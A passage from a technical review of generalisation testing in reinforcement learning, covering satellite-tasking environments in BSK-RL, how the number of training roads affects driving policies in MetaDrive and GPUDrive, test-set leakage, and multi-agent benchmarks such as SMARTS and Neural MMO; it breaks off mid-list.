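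Even in a deterministic simulator, a policy may be unable to predict what happens next because it observes only part of the state. In *Scalable Autonomous Decentralized Constellation Tasking on Asynchronous Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (Stephenson and Schaub, 2024), satellites photographed wildfires that started at random times and places. A forward-looking instrument detected the fires only about seven minutes before the satellite reached them, so the policy could not plan its whole route in advance.

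Researchers can also hold out part of a parameter's range, as in MetaDrive's friction test. For example, they could train a policy with batteries that start 50% to 100% full and test it with batteries that start 30% to 50% full, keeping everything else the same.

### Changing a mission one part at a time

In the basic scanning mission, every place on Earth is worth the same. The policy has to manage power, storage and wheel speed, but it never has to choose what to photograph.

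The first change replaces this uniform reward with a list of requests. The user switches to a scenario with separate targets, a rewarder that rewards each target only once, and an action for photographing one of the next few targets. The AVS Lab's *Target Scenarios* describes two layouts, one with targets spread evenly over the globe and the other with targets near cities. The number of targets can be fixed or random, and each target has a priority between 0 and 1 by default.

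The AVS Lab's *Agile Earth-Observing Satellite Environment* uses 3,000 targets. The policy has to account for the time needed to turn from one target to the next and the short time each is in view. Photographing one important target may mean missing three ordinary ones. When the targets are cities, the policy also has to handle regions crowded with targets followed by long stretches of ocean.

Only some of these changes allow a zero-shot test. A policy trained on evenly spread targets can be tested on city targets without retraining, because its observations and actions keep the same form. But a policy trained to choose among four modes has no output for "photograph the third target", so switching from scanning to requests requires a new policy.

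The AVS Lab's *Asynchronous Multiagent Decision Making* next adds satellites, placing four copies of the scanning satellite in two orbital planes at 500 km altitude. Each satellite draws its own battery charge, storage level and wheel speeds, but one function sets all four orbits together. If each satellite drew its orbit separately, two might start almost side by side.

For scanning, adding satellites doesn't affect the policy, because they don't interact. When satellites share a list of requests, however, each target earns a reward only once, so the policy has to avoid targets that another satellite has already photographed or is about to photograph.

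How well it can do this depends on the communication rule. The AVS Lab provides three basic options:

- **No communication:** Each satellite has only its own record of completed requests. This is the default.
- **Free communication:** Every satellite shares its record with every other satellite after each step.
- **Line of sight:** Two satellites share their records only if the Earth does not block the straight line between them.

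A variant of the line-of-sight rule lets satellites relay records through one another. The user can also set a minimum time between exchanges. In the wildfire study, Stephenson and Schaub made communication free and instantaneous but allowed it only once every five minutes.

If the user switches the four satellites from free communication to line of sight, two satellites can share records directly only when the Earth doesn't block the view between them. At 500 km, this means they must be within about 44 degrees of each other, measured from the Earth's centre. Two satellites on opposite sides of the same orbit therefore never have line of sight and can share records only through a satellite in the other plane. The policy then has to choose targets using a record that may be out of date. With no communication, it receives no information about what the other satellites have done.

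The AVS Lab notes that free communication often works much like the stricter rules when there are many satellites or they fly close together. Switching to line-of-sight communication is therefore a weak test for a dense constellation, though it could be a severe one for a sparse constellation.

The last change is to add clouds. The AVS Lab's *Cloud Environment* gives each target a true cloud cover, which the satellite can't see, and a forecast, which it can. The rewarder pays nothing when the true cover is above 70%. Below that level, the reward for a target that one satellite has photographed is

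reward = priority × (1 − cloud cover / 0.7)

In the tutorial's sample run, one target has a priority of 0.99 and a forecast of 69.5% cloud. If the forecast is right, a picture of it earns less than 0.01. Another target has a priority of 0.79, but its forecast of 1% cloud makes it worth about 0.78. A policy that ranked targets by priority alone would choose the first over the second.

The tutorial draws true cloud cover evenly between 0% and about 135%, then counts anything above 100% as full cover. About a quarter of targets are therefore fully overcast, and nearly half earn no reward. The forecasts are very accurate, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1 to 5 percentage points. Good results in this mission would show that a policy can use accurate forecasts, but not that it can cope with poor ones.

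Stephenson and Schaub say that an earlier study added clouds by changing only the scenario and the rewarder. The tutorial also adds the forecast and its uncertainty to the observation list, though this is optional. A policy trained under clear skies can run unchanged under clouds without these observations, but it can't tell which targets to avoid. Adding them changes the policy's inputs, so it needs new training.

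The AVS Lab's *Cloud Environment with Re-imaging* goes a step further and lets satellites photograph a target again. If P is the probability that the satellite has already seen the target successfully, and c is the forecast cloud cover, another picture raises the probability to

P′ = P + (1 − P) · (1 − c) · β

The factor β is near 0 within a few minutes of the last picture, because the same cloud is probably still there, and rises to near 1 as more time passes. Suppose P is 0.5 and the forecast is 40% cloud. With the tutorial's settings, a picture taken 30 minutes after the last one raises P to about 0.80, but one taken after five minutes raises it only to 0.505. The policy now has to choose when to return to a target as well as whether to photograph it.

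### Actions of unequal length

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, counts every action as one step, but satellite actions take different amounts of time. Photographing a target may take seconds or minutes, depending on how far the satellite has to turn, and BSK-RL ends the action as soon as the satellite takes the picture or the target goes out of view. A model that includes these durations is called a semi-Markov decision process.

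The durations matter because learning algorithms usually give later rewards less weight. They do this by multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step before it arrives. Counting steps would treat a 45-second action and a 150-second action as equal delays. Stephenson and Schaub count time instead. If the actions last Δt₁, Δt₂ and so on, and earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the total value is

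V = γ^(Δt₁) · r₁ + γ^(Δt₁ + Δt₂) · r₂ + …

The AVS Lab sets γ to 0.99997 per second in its four-satellite tutorial. A reward one orbit away then counts for about 84% of its value, and a reward at the end of the five-orbit episode for about 43%.

Because actions differ in length, multiple satellites also make decisions at different times. In the tutorial, scanning takes 150 seconds, charging 120, downlinking 80 and desaturating 45. Suppose satellite A starts scanning, B charging, C downlinking and D desaturating at the same moment. D finishes after 45 seconds and chooses to scan while the others continue. C finishes at 80 seconds and starts charging. B chooses again at 120 seconds and A at 150.

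By then the simulator has run four steps, lasting 45, 35, 40 and 30 seconds, but A has made only one decision. During training, the AVS Lab's code merges A's four steps into a single 150-second action so that the algorithm doesn't learn from three decisions A never made.

This approach assumes that the satellites' actions do not depend closely on each other's timing. It suits satellites that photograph separate targets and occasionally share records. It would work less well if two satellites had to photograph the same place at the same moment, because neither could wait for the other or interrupt its action.

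In the wildfire study, Stephenson and Schaub trained one policy for all the satellites on their combined experience. They argue that this avoids the non-stationarity that arises when several policies keep adapting to each other. Sharing a policy removes that feedback, but each satellite's neighbours still change their behavior whenever the policy changes. Researchers can also put the same policy on any number of satellites, which is useful for testing.

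### One mission, three environment classes

BSK-RL has three environment classes, which connect the same mission parts to learning software in different ways. According to the AVS Lab, SatelliteTasking is for training a single satellite and works with most reinforcement-learning libraries. GeneralSatelliteTasking is for testing one or more satellites. ConstellationTasking is for multi-agent training and uses PettingZoo, a standard interface for environments with several agents.

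The testing class returns one reward for the whole group, which is enough to score a constellation but does not show which satellite earned it. ConstellationTasking returns a separate reward for each satellite, so a multi-agent algorithm can learn from each one's results.

A researcher can train a policy in SatelliteTasking and run copies of it in GeneralSatelliteTasking without further training. This tests whether a policy trained alone can work in a group. The satellite and its observation and action lists stay the same, so the other satellites are the only new condition.

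### Additions since the 2024 paper

When Stephenson and Schaub presented BSK-RL in October 2024, its policies could choose only from a fixed list of actions. The AVS Lab's *Release Notes* show that version 1.2.0, released in July 2025, added continuous actions, such as firing a thruster by a chosen amount. The same version also let users group several satellites into a "meta-agent", in which one policy receives all their observations and chooses all their actions.

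The same version added missions in which one spacecraft inspects another. The AVS Lab's *RSO Inspection* describes a rewarder that gives the spacecraft reward for each new part of the target's surface it inspects. It can also give a bonus for inspecting 90% of the sunlit parts. Satellites can now have several rewarders at once, and some reward weights can change between episodes. If the policy observes these weights, a researcher can test whether the policy adjusts when operators change their priorities.

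Users can also test equipment faults. The AVS Lab's *Fault Environment Example* gives a satellite four reaction wheels and limits one to 1 watt of power. The user sets the fault's probability and start time. The policy receives the wheel speeds but no warning of the fault, so it must control a satellite that turns differently from usual. A researcher could train a policy without faults and then test it with a fault in every episode.

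Communication can now take time as well. Under the older rules, sharing was automatic and took no time away from imaging. In the AVS Lab's *Broadcast Communication*, a satellite shares its record only if it chooses a broadcast action, which takes 15 seconds it could have spent taking pictures. The policy therefore has to account for whether the other satellites need its information.

The AVS Lab's *Examples* now lists four ready-made benchmarks: basic scanning with limited resources, imaging with one satellite, imaging with a constellation, and inspection. Each includes simulation and training settings, so different teams can start from the same point.

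BSK-RL is still being developed, and the AVS Lab's package page lists version 1.3.11, signed on 9 November 2026. Researchers should test a policy on the version they trained it on. For example, in version 1.2.19 the AVS Lab corrected an error in how BSK-RL calculated the rate at which the angle to a target changes. A policy trained with the old calculation would receive different numbers for the same situation in the new version, and a drop in its score could look like a failure to generalise.

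## Controlled experiments on the number of training roads

The most direct test of whether varied training helps is to change only the number of training scenarios. Researchers train one policy on a single generated road, another on a few roads, and so on up to a thousand, then test them all on the same held-out roads. In these PGDrive and MetaDrive experiments, one learning vehicle drives among traffic that follows fixed rules, so the results don't show how a policy would drive among other learning vehicles.

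### From one road to a thousand

Li and colleagues ran this experiment in 2020 on PGDrive. They made seven training sets, ranging from one scenario to 1,000, and a single test set from different seeds. Every road had three lanes, and the traffic density was 0.1. They repeated each training run five times and averaged the results.

The policy controlled the steering, accelerator and brake. It received 240 distance readings, similar to those of a laser scanner, with a range of 50 metres. It also received the car's motion, the direction of its route and the positions of the four nearest vehicles. Most of its reward came from moving forward, at one point per metre. Reaching the destination added 20 points, a crash subtracted 10 and leaving the road subtracted 5.

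Li and colleagues compared success rates because total reward depends heavily on road length. A car that crashes 300 metres into a long road collects about 290 points, while one that completes a 200-metre road collects about 220.

They trained policies with two common algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from experience collected with the current policy, then discards that experience. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores and reuses old experience, so it usually needs less driving. PPO trained for up to 10 million 0.1-second steps, or about 278 hours of driving, and SAC for a tenth of that.

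With one training road, both SAC and PPO produced policies that did much better in training than on the test roads. As the number of training roads grew, test success rose, and vehicles crashed or left the road less often. With the larger sets, test performance could match training performance. SAC generalised better than PPO and gave steadier results. The paper shows the success rates only as curves, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

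The gap between training and test scores narrowed partly because performance on the training roads fell as their number grew, as also happened with the smaller network in the CoinRun game experiments. The rise in the test score is therefore a more important result than the narrower gap.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in MetaDrive in 2021, again with PPO, SAC and five training seeds. They removed a small penalty for abrupt steering from the reward and halved the bonus for arrival. The gap was again large with one training road and closed as the number of roads increased, so the result doesn't depend on one exact reward formula. But the same group ran both experiments on closely related software, so the second is not an independent confirmation.

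### Why more roads should help

On a single road, a policy can earn full reward by memorising the route. It might learn to steer left whenever its distance readings match those at a particular point. On a thousand roads, similar readings may come before a left bend, a right bend or a junction, so always steering left in response often causes a crash. The policy earns more by responding to the shape of the road ahead.

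Training on N scenarios pushes up the average score

(1/N) · [R(π, c₁) + R(π, c₂) + … + R(π, c_N)]

where R(π, c) is the score of policy π in scenario c. Suppose a habit turns certain failure into certain success on one road and has no effect elsewhere. It adds 100 percentage points to the average success rate when N is 1, but only 0.1 points when N is 1,000. If it also causes failures on two other roads, it lowers the average, and training discourages it.

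With a fixed training budget, adding roads also leaves less time to memorise each one. With 1,000 roads, PPO's 10 million steps allowed an average of 17 minutes of driving per road, and SAC's budget allowed 100 seconds. This may also be why training scores fell.

### Separating number from variety

A larger set of training roads probably also has more types of block and more arrangements of traffic. The basic experiment cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the number of roads.

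A rough calculation shows how this matters for small sets. Suppose every map has three blocks and all seven block types are equally likely. The chance that N maps contain no roundabout is

(6/7)^(3N)

The chance that the training maps include no roundabout is 63% for one map, 10% for five and about one in 10,000 for twenty. A policy trained on one map has therefore probably never encountered a roundabout, so if it fails at one in the test, the cause may be inexperience rather than memorisation. Beyond about twenty, extra maps mainly add new shapes and combinations of familiar blocks.

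A cleaner comparison would vary only the shapes of the blocks or only the traffic.

In 2020, Li and colleagues varied some conditions separately. They trained one policy at a traffic density of 0.1 and another at densities from 0 to 0.4. The second did better at every density tested, including 0.5 and 0.6, which neither policy had encountered in training. But it had also trained in heavier traffic on average, at a density of about 0.2 if all densities were equally likely. A third policy, trained at a fixed density of 0.2, would have helped show whether the variation itself mattered.

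Their test of wheel friction suggests that difficulty can matter too. Policies trained on a more slippery road, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, generalised better than those trained at 1.0. Each group trained at only one friction value, so the improvement did not come from added variety.

Another experiment trained one policy on 100 maps of three blocks and another on 300 maps of one block, so each trained on 300 blocks in total. Both learned their training tasks, but the policy trained on three-block maps did better on new three-block maps. Learning each type of block separately was not enough, perhaps because the car must leave one block in a suitable position and at a suitable speed for the next. The test maps also had the same number of blocks as the better policy's training maps, which probably gave it an advantage.

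A large number of similar scenarios doesn't make up for missing types. In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025), policies trained on 1,000 scenarios of a single type did well on new scenarios of that type but generalised poorly to others.

### Collisions on unfamiliar roads

Li and colleagues also tested whether safe driving carries over to new roads. They scattered obstacles over the maps and, as in MetaDrive's safety task, counted each collision as a cost of 1. They then compared two ways of discouraging collisions. Reward shaping subtracts the cost directly from the reward. The Lagrangian method instead sets a limit d on the average cost and trains the policy on

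R − λ · (C − d)

where R is the total reward, C is the total cost and λ is a penalty weight that changes during training. When the average cost is above d, λ rises and collisions become more expensive. When the cost is below d, λ falls towards zero.

In the 2020 experiment, the limit was 3. With few training scenes, both reward shaping and the Lagrangian method had a low cost in training and a high cost on new maps. Training on more scenes reduced the test cost, which was about half as high with the Lagrangian method as with reward shaping. The 2021 experiment, which also used PPO, showed the same overfitting.

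The Lagrangian method can fail in this way because it enforces the limit only during training. A policy may meet the limit by learning where the obstacles are on a few maps. On a new map, λ no longer affects what the policy does, and nothing keeps the cost below d.

Li and colleagues give exact test results for a separate comparison of safety methods in 2021, in which the cost limit was 1:

| Method | Success rate (%) | Average cost |
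|---|---|---|
| SAC with reward shaping | 80.1 | 3.38 |
| SAC with a cost limit | 71.4 | 1.90 |
| PPO with reward shaping | 20.7 | 3.33 |
| PPO with a cost limit | 47.7 | 1.82 |
| Imitation of human driving | 1 | 1.00 |

According to Li and colleagues, SAC with a cost limit satisfied the safety constraint during training. In the test, however, its average cost was nearly twice the limit. PPO's low success rates may be partly due to short training, since each SAC and PPO policy trained for only 500,000 steps, a twentieth of PPO's maximum in the 2020 experiment.

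The policy that imitated human drivers had the lowest cost but almost never reached its destination. A car that stops or leaves the road early has few chances to hit anything, so researchers need to report collisions alongside success or distance travelled.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) encountered the same problem in MetaDrive in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They used a model that compares images with text to give the policy extra reward when the view from the car looked safe. On their hardest setting, this reduced the share of episodes with a cost above 100 from 31.6% to 19.4%. But in 28.6% of episodes with the policies trained this way, the car had no collisions and earned very little reward, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary policies, so some of the apparent safety gain may have come from cars that barely drove.

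### Checking that the test roads are new

These experiments depend on keeping the test roads out of training, which is easy to get wrong. In an earlier paper, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, planned to test their policies on seeds 10,000 to 10,019. They found that their MetaDrive setup chose each scenario with the formula

scenario = seed mod number of scenarios

where "mod" means the remainder after division. With the default of 100 scenarios, seed 10,000 gives scenario 0 and seed 10,019 gives scenario 19. All twenty test scenarios were therefore in the training set.

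To fix this, they raised the number of scenarios to 10,000 and described the test scenarios as unseen. But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the test seeds still mapped to scenarios 0 to 19. In their later paper, published in September 2026, they acknowledge that every test seed falls inside the training pool and no longer present the results as a held-out test.

The policies may never have driven some of these scenarios, since a million training steps over 10,000 scenarios is only 100 steps each. Researchers still can't treat them as held out. MetaDrive's documentation describes a safer method, which gives the test environment its own range of seeds. Researchers can also record which scenarios the simulator loads in training and in testing, and check that none appears in both.

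Tetteh and Fleming also found that MetaDrive can change the traffic at every reset, even when the scenario seed stays the same. When it does, a training set of one road may contain many arrangements of traffic, and two policies tested on the same seed may face different vehicles. For their September tests, they fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for each episode.

They also measured how much results vary between training runs. Two sets of policies trained with the same settings differed by 7 to 8 percentage points in the share of episodes with a cost above 100. Small differences between neighbouring training-set sizes may therefore be due to chance, even after averaging over five seeds. A large gap that shrinks steadily over seven sizes is harder to explain by chance.

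Teams also split training and test tasks differently. *Vintix II* (2026) notes that the original MetaDrive paper did not specify a split, and uses 16 MetaDrive tasks for training and five for testing. Scores from such a small test set can't be compared directly with scores from hundreds of generated roads.

### Larger experiments in 2025 and 2026

Newer simulators allow training on far more scenes. The main experiments use road maps and starting positions from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings. One policy controls all the vehicles in a scene and learns by self-play. These experiments therefore test the same idea as Li and colleagues but do not exactly repeat the original experiment.

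*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes in the GPUDrive simulator. It found no significant gap between training and test performance with 10,000 scenes or more. Vehicles reached 99.84% of their goals in training scenes and 99.81% in 10,000 held-out scenes.

These figures overstate performance because many vehicles started next to their goals and only had to stay there. Excluding these vehicles lowers the goal rate to 99.40%. Scenes contain many vehicles, so even with a small failure rate per vehicle, at least one vehicle collided, left the road or missed its goal in about 9% of the held-out scenes.

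Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, give exact scores over a wider range. They trained policies on 10 to 50,000 scenes with the same reward. They tested one vehicle at a time on 200 held-out scenes, chosen because the original vehicle's path crossed those of many others. The other vehicles followed either IDM, as in most MetaDrive traffic, or their recorded paths. Success meant reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

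| Training scenes | Success in IDM traffic (%) | At-fault collisions in IDM traffic (%) | Success in recorded traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.6 | 42.8 | 31.2 |
| 100 | 57.7 | 28.9 | 59.8 |
| 1,000 | 84.2 | 5.8 | 86.8 |
| 10,000 | 87.6 | 3.2 | 89.1 |
| 50,000 | 89.3 | 3.8 | 90.8 |

Recent results are strong evidence that training on more scenes improves performance on new ones. In IDM traffic, the success rate rose by 55 percentage points between 10 and 1,000 training scenes, but by only five more points between 1,000 and 50,000. At-fault collisions did not fall after 10,000 scenes.

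The last steps are too small to interpret with confidence. The published margins of error, about one point or less, are calculated from the 2,000 test runs behind each score. The training settings list a single seed, so these margins don't include the chance differences between training runs that Tetteh and Fleming measured.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies to stay close to a model of human driving. With only ten scenes, a model based on 30 minutes of human driving raised success in IDM traffic from 29.6% to 43.2%. With 50,000 scenes, it made almost no difference (89.3% without it and 89.0% with it). Human examples partly made up for a shortage of scenes, but adding scenes helped much more.

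Researchers may also be able to get more variety from each map. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recorded road maps but generates new traffic, pedestrians, signals, goals and vehicle characteristics for each episode. Its policy achieved the best results on two established driving benchmarks. Because the training combined many maps with these other changes, the results don't show how many maps a policy needs when everything else varies.

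Even a very large training set may lack conditions that a policy will later face. In the 2021 MetaDrive study, adding generated roads did not improve success on scenes recorded by Waymo. When Cornelisse and colleagues moved the goals behind the cars in 13 test scenes, the 2025 GPUDrive policies reached 53.5% of them, down from 100%. Fewer than 2% of vehicles in the training data had to reverse or make a U-turn.

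## Experiments with many learning vehicles

When several vehicles learn on the same road, each policy adapts to the other drivers as well as to the road, so a full test should change both. The main multi-agent experiments in MetaDrive and SMARTS trained a group of vehicles together and then scored those same vehicles. They show which tasks and learning methods are difficult, but they are weak evidence of how a policy would drive among vehicles it did not train with.

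### Groups of learning cars in MetaDrive

Li and colleagues built five fixed layouts for groups of learning cars and added a sixth task on generated maps.

| Task | Cars at the start | What the cars have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | Merge into and leave a two-lane roundabout with four arms |
| Intersection | 30 | Cross, turn or make U-turns at an unprotected four-way junction |
| Tollgate | 40 | Queue, stop at a gate for three seconds, then drive on |
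| Bottleneck | 20 | Take turns where the road narrows |
| Parking lot | 10 | Enter or leave a lot with eight spaces, reversing if necessary |
| Generated maps | Not stated | Cross a random map made of three blocks |

When one car finishes or crashes, another immediately replaces it, so the road stays busy. Each car earns reward for its own progress and none directly for helping the others.

The team compared five learning methods:

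- **Independent PPO:** Each car learns only from its own experience.
- **Mean-field PPO:** During training, the part of the program that evaluates a car's situation also receives the average state of the cars within 10 metres.
- **Concatenated PPO:** The evaluator receives the separate states of the four nearest cars instead of an average.
- **Curriculum learning:** Training moves from easier versions of the task to harder ones.
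- **CoPO (coordinated policy optimization):** Each car also gives some weight to the results of its neighbours and of the whole group.

The table gives the success rate in percent, followed by the spread between training runs.

| Method | Bottleneck | Tollgate | Intersection | Roundabout | Parking lot | Generated maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 74.2 ± 15.9 | 74.7 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 9.2 | 64.6 ± 5.2 | 20.9 ± 5.7 | 83.8 ± 4.4 |
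| Mean-field PPO | 65.3 ± 17.1 | 48.6 ± 32.8 | 71.6 ± 7.8 | 69.0 ± 4.8 | 14.4 ± 4.9 | 79.6 ± 4.7 |
| Concatenated PPO | 51.9 ± 17.0 | 31.9 ± 26.0 | 62.7 ± 12.5 | 64.5 ± 8.5 | 4.7 ± 3.8 | 75.4 ± 8.7 |
| Curriculum learning | 66.5 ± 10.5 | 53.0 ± 22.9 | 67.9 ± 15.0 | 81.5 ± 4.5 | 16.2 ± 8.9 | 78.0 ± 7.0 |
| CoPO | 73.4 ± 16.7 | 79.7 ± 13.9 | 77.8 ± 3.0 | 73.7 ± 4.6 | 21.0 ± 3.6 | 80.2 ± 4.2 |

The best method depended on the road. Curriculum learning led at the roundabout by almost eight points, but its success rate at the tollgate was only 53%. CoPO did best at the tollgate and the intersection. On generated maps, independent PPO scored 3.6 points higher than CoPO, but that lead was smaller than the spread of either method's scores.

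Mean-field PPO's result at the tollgate is especially uncertain, with a range of 16% to 81% within one spread of its average. Perhaps the cars learned to queue in some training runs and blocked the gates in others.

More information about neighbouring cars did not reliably improve results. Concatenated PPO did worse than mean-field PPO on every road, and independent PPO beat both on five of the six. Li and colleagues suggest that concatenated PPO's list of the four nearest cars makes learning harder because it greatly enlarges the input and the cars on it keep changing.

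The scores on generated maps may not be evidence of generalisation. Li and colleagues describe separate training and test maps for their single-car experiments but not for the multi-agent task, so the 83.8% may be a score on maps the cars trained on. They also point out that swapping MetaDrive's agent manager would let researchers test how multi-agent methods generalise, but they report no such test.

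Four of the five methods got their highest score on the randomly generated maps, so these maps aren't necessarily harder than fixed ones. Lighter traffic could explain the higher scores, but the paper doesn't give the number of cars.

Later studies have used similar designs. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics*, trained groups of ten cars in MetaDrive's predefined scenarios for 2,000 episodes. Their method discourages policies that lose cars to crashes or to leaving the road. It performed well against existing methods, but the main text doesn't describe tests on held-out maps or with unfamiliar partners. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports another trial with 2,000 training episodes in predefined scenarios, where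 a new method earned about as much total reward as existing ones. Both studies used only 10 episodes for each evaluation, so their error bars are wide.

The rule for ending an episode also affects what a group's score means. Hazra and colleagues ended a training episode when more than half the cars were out, but ended an evaluation episode as soon as one car was out. If each of ten cars independently had a 95% chance of staying on the road without a crash, all ten would succeed in only about 60% of episodes. Researchers should therefore state whether a success rate is per car or per group.

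### SMARTS with and without other traffic

Zhou and colleagues tested seven algorithms in three SMARTS scenarios. In two-way traffic, cars drive straight past oncoming cars. In the double merge, cars join a shared stretch of road from both sides, and each has to weave across to the opposite side before the road splits again. The third is an unprotected intersection.

Each learning car had its own mission. The team scored these cars first without other traffic and then with random social vehicles controlled by SUMO. Every algorithm had the same observations, actions and rewards, and each score is an average over 10 episodes.

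DQN and PPO trained each car independently. CommNet controlled the cars as one system in which they exchanged learned messages. The other four algorithms shared some information during training. In MADDPG, for example, each car acts on its own observations, but during training its evaluator also receives the other cars' observations and actions.

The table shows the percentage of missions completed, first without social vehicles and then with them.

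| Algorithm | Two-way traffic | Double merge | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 97 / 60 | 23 / 23 | 20 / 5 |
| PPO | 100 / 75 | 100 / 98 | 7 / 45 |
| MAAC | 100 / 75 | 58 / 60 | 100 / 68 |
| MF-AC | 80 / 50 | 40 / 30 | 40 / 37 |
| Networked Fitted-Q | 30 / 20 | 25 / 20 | 23 / 20 |
| CommNet | 96 / 65 | 45 / 50 | 70 / 45 |
| MADDPG | 100 / 87 | 90 / 80 | 100 / 70 |

MADDPG did best overall. At the intersection, adding social vehicles lowered its mission completion rate from 100% to 70% and raised its collision rate from zero to 30%. Zhou and colleagues think the extra information helped its cars learn to interact.

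The paper also states that all algorithms scored higher without social vehicles, but PPO's completion rate at the intersection rose from 7% to 45% when this traffic was added. Its collision rate also rose, from 10% to 50%. Without traffic, most of PPO's cars neither crashed nor arrived, and they may have learned to wait until the episode ended.

The paper does not state whether the team trained each algorithm separately for the two traffic conditions. If the team did, MADDPG's 30-point drop shows that busy intersections are harder. The drop would show a failure to generalise only if the cars had trained without social vehicles and first encountered them in the test.

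CommNet's result in the double merge without social vehicles is also uncertain. The main results list a collision rate of 70% and a completion rate of 25%, while the fuller results in the appendix, used above, list 46% and 45%. The main figures are identical to those for Networked Fitted-Q in the appendix, so they may be a copying error. If the main figures were correct, adding traffic would have doubled CommNet's completion rate.

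Zhou and colleagues list "generalization" among their metrics and define it as robustness to changes in the scenario, but their results tables contain no score for it. They do measure how the cars drove, including speed and smoothness, which can help explain why two policies with similar completion rates behave differently in traffic.

### Why new drivers are a separate test

Cars that train together can come to depend on each other's habits. In the double merge, for example, Zhou and colleagues describe a car learning to expect that "some of them will give me the gap", but drivers it has not trained with may not give way.

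Suppose two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, and only one can pass at a time. The northbound car learns to go first in some training runs, and the southbound car does in others. Either rule works if both cars follow it. But if the two rules are equally common and we pair cars from different runs at random, their rules will conflict half the time, and either both cars will enter the narrow stretch or both will wait.

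In this example, the success rate falls from 100% to 50% on the same road. Testing the original pairs on a hundred new roads would not reveal the problem, because both cars would still follow the same rule.

The difference can be written as two separate gaps. Let R(π, ρ, c) be the score of policy π on map c when the other vehicles follow policies ρ. If ρ′ stands for unfamiliar policies and c′ for held-out maps, then

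map gap = R(π, ρ, c) − R(π, ρ, c′)

partner gap = R(π, ρ, c) − R(π, ρ′, c)

where each R is an average over the maps and partners in question. A policy can have a small map gap and a large partner gap, or the reverse.

Adding more copies of the same policy makes the road more crowded without changing the drivers' habits. To measure the partner gap, researchers need drivers from other sources, such as separate training runs, other algorithms, hand-written rules or models of human driving.

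### Unfamiliar opponents in Neural MMO

One way to obtain many unfamiliar policies is to hold a competition. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in Neural MMO, a game-like simulator that places large populations of agents in procedurally generated worlds.

Each entrant built a team of eight agents to compete against 120 others. In one track, the organisers supplied the opposing policies, at three levels of difficulty. In the main track, the opponents were the teams of 15 other entrants. A team therefore had to deal with strategies it had not met in training.

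The challenge received 1,679 submissions. In the first round, 48 teams qualified. Twenty then won some games against stronger policies that the organisers had trained for the second round, and 16 of them reached the third. Seven teams won some games against even stronger policies, and six were convincingly better than the organisers' best.

Two of the top five entries used hand-written rules, two used learning and one combined the two approaches. Chen and colleagues found that rule-based entries worked sooner but coped less well as opponents became more complex. Teams' performance also changed between stages, and entries with the same score could have different strengths, so a policy's rank against one set of opponents does not reliably predict its rank against another.

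This design tests unfamiliar opponents much more directly than the MetaDrive and SMARTS experiments do. But Chen and colleagues do not compare each team's results against familiar and unfamiliar opponents, so the partner gap remains unknown. Because all eight members of a team came from the same entrant, the challenge also did not test whether an agent could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, as a car must cooperate with unfamiliar cars when it merges.

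The organisers kept a pool of 20 submitted policies for later research. The pool gives researchers varied opponents, provided they keep some of the policies out of training.

### Disturbing one agent or all of them

Another way to change the other agents is to disturb what they observe or do. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments of this kind on 18 tasks involving robot hands, groups of small drones, road-network control and voltage control. None of the tasks involved driving a car, so the study is indirect evidence about traffic.

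The team trained agents in 34 configurations, with five training seeds for each task. They then tested the trained groups under 27 conditions, consisting of normal operation and two tests for each of 13 disturbances:

5 seeds × 18 tasks × 34 configurations × 27 conditions = 82,620

Six disturbances changed the agents' observations, six changed their actions, and one changed physical properties such as mass or speed. For observations and actions, the team used random disturbances as well as ones designed to do harm. They applied each disturbance either weakly to every agent or more strongly to one agent. An agent with disturbed actions followed the mixture

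ε · π̂ + (1 − ε) · π

where π is its normal policy and π̂ is the disruptive one. The weight ε was 0.1 when every agent was affected and 0.2 when only one was.

The robustness test measured how well the agents worked while the disturbance continued. The resilience test measured how well they recovered, once the disturbance stopped, from the situation it had caused. A group of drones might keep flying in steady wind but fail to regroup after a gust scatters them.

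Groups that coped well with one type of disturbance did not reliably cope with another. Scores were much less closely related across observation, action and physical disturbances than within each type. Similarly, groups that coped with a small disturbance to every agent did not reliably cope with a large disturbance to one agent.

Li, Mao and colleagues call these scores "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests do not support so strong a claim. The tests show that the correlations differ between groups of disturbances, not that any correlation is zero. The result is still a good reason to test the types of disturbance separately.

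MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions, perhaps because it adds noise to its actions throughout training, while MAPPO and HAPPO, two methods from the PPO family, were more robust to disturbed observations. Performance under normal conditions correlated with robustness to mild disturbances, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

Sharing one policy among all agents often made performance worse, both with and without disturbances. Li, Mao and colleagues suggest that a shared policy leads each agent to act as if the others behave as it does, which is no longer true when something disturbs one of them. The two cars on the narrow road had a similar problem.

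The study also found that better training settings raised robustness by an average of 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. But the team chose the best settings for each task by their combined scores for normal performance, robustness and resilience, so these gains are not a held-out result. A fairer test would choose the settings using some disturbances and measure the improvement on others.

### New maps for the same policy

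Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik (2025) separate training and test maps more clearly in *CAMAR*, a simulator in which circular robots move towards individual goals without hitting obstacles or each other. They compared it with 18 existing multi-agent environments and found that only a few of these require policies to generalise across different maps or tasks.

CAMAR has three levels of testing:

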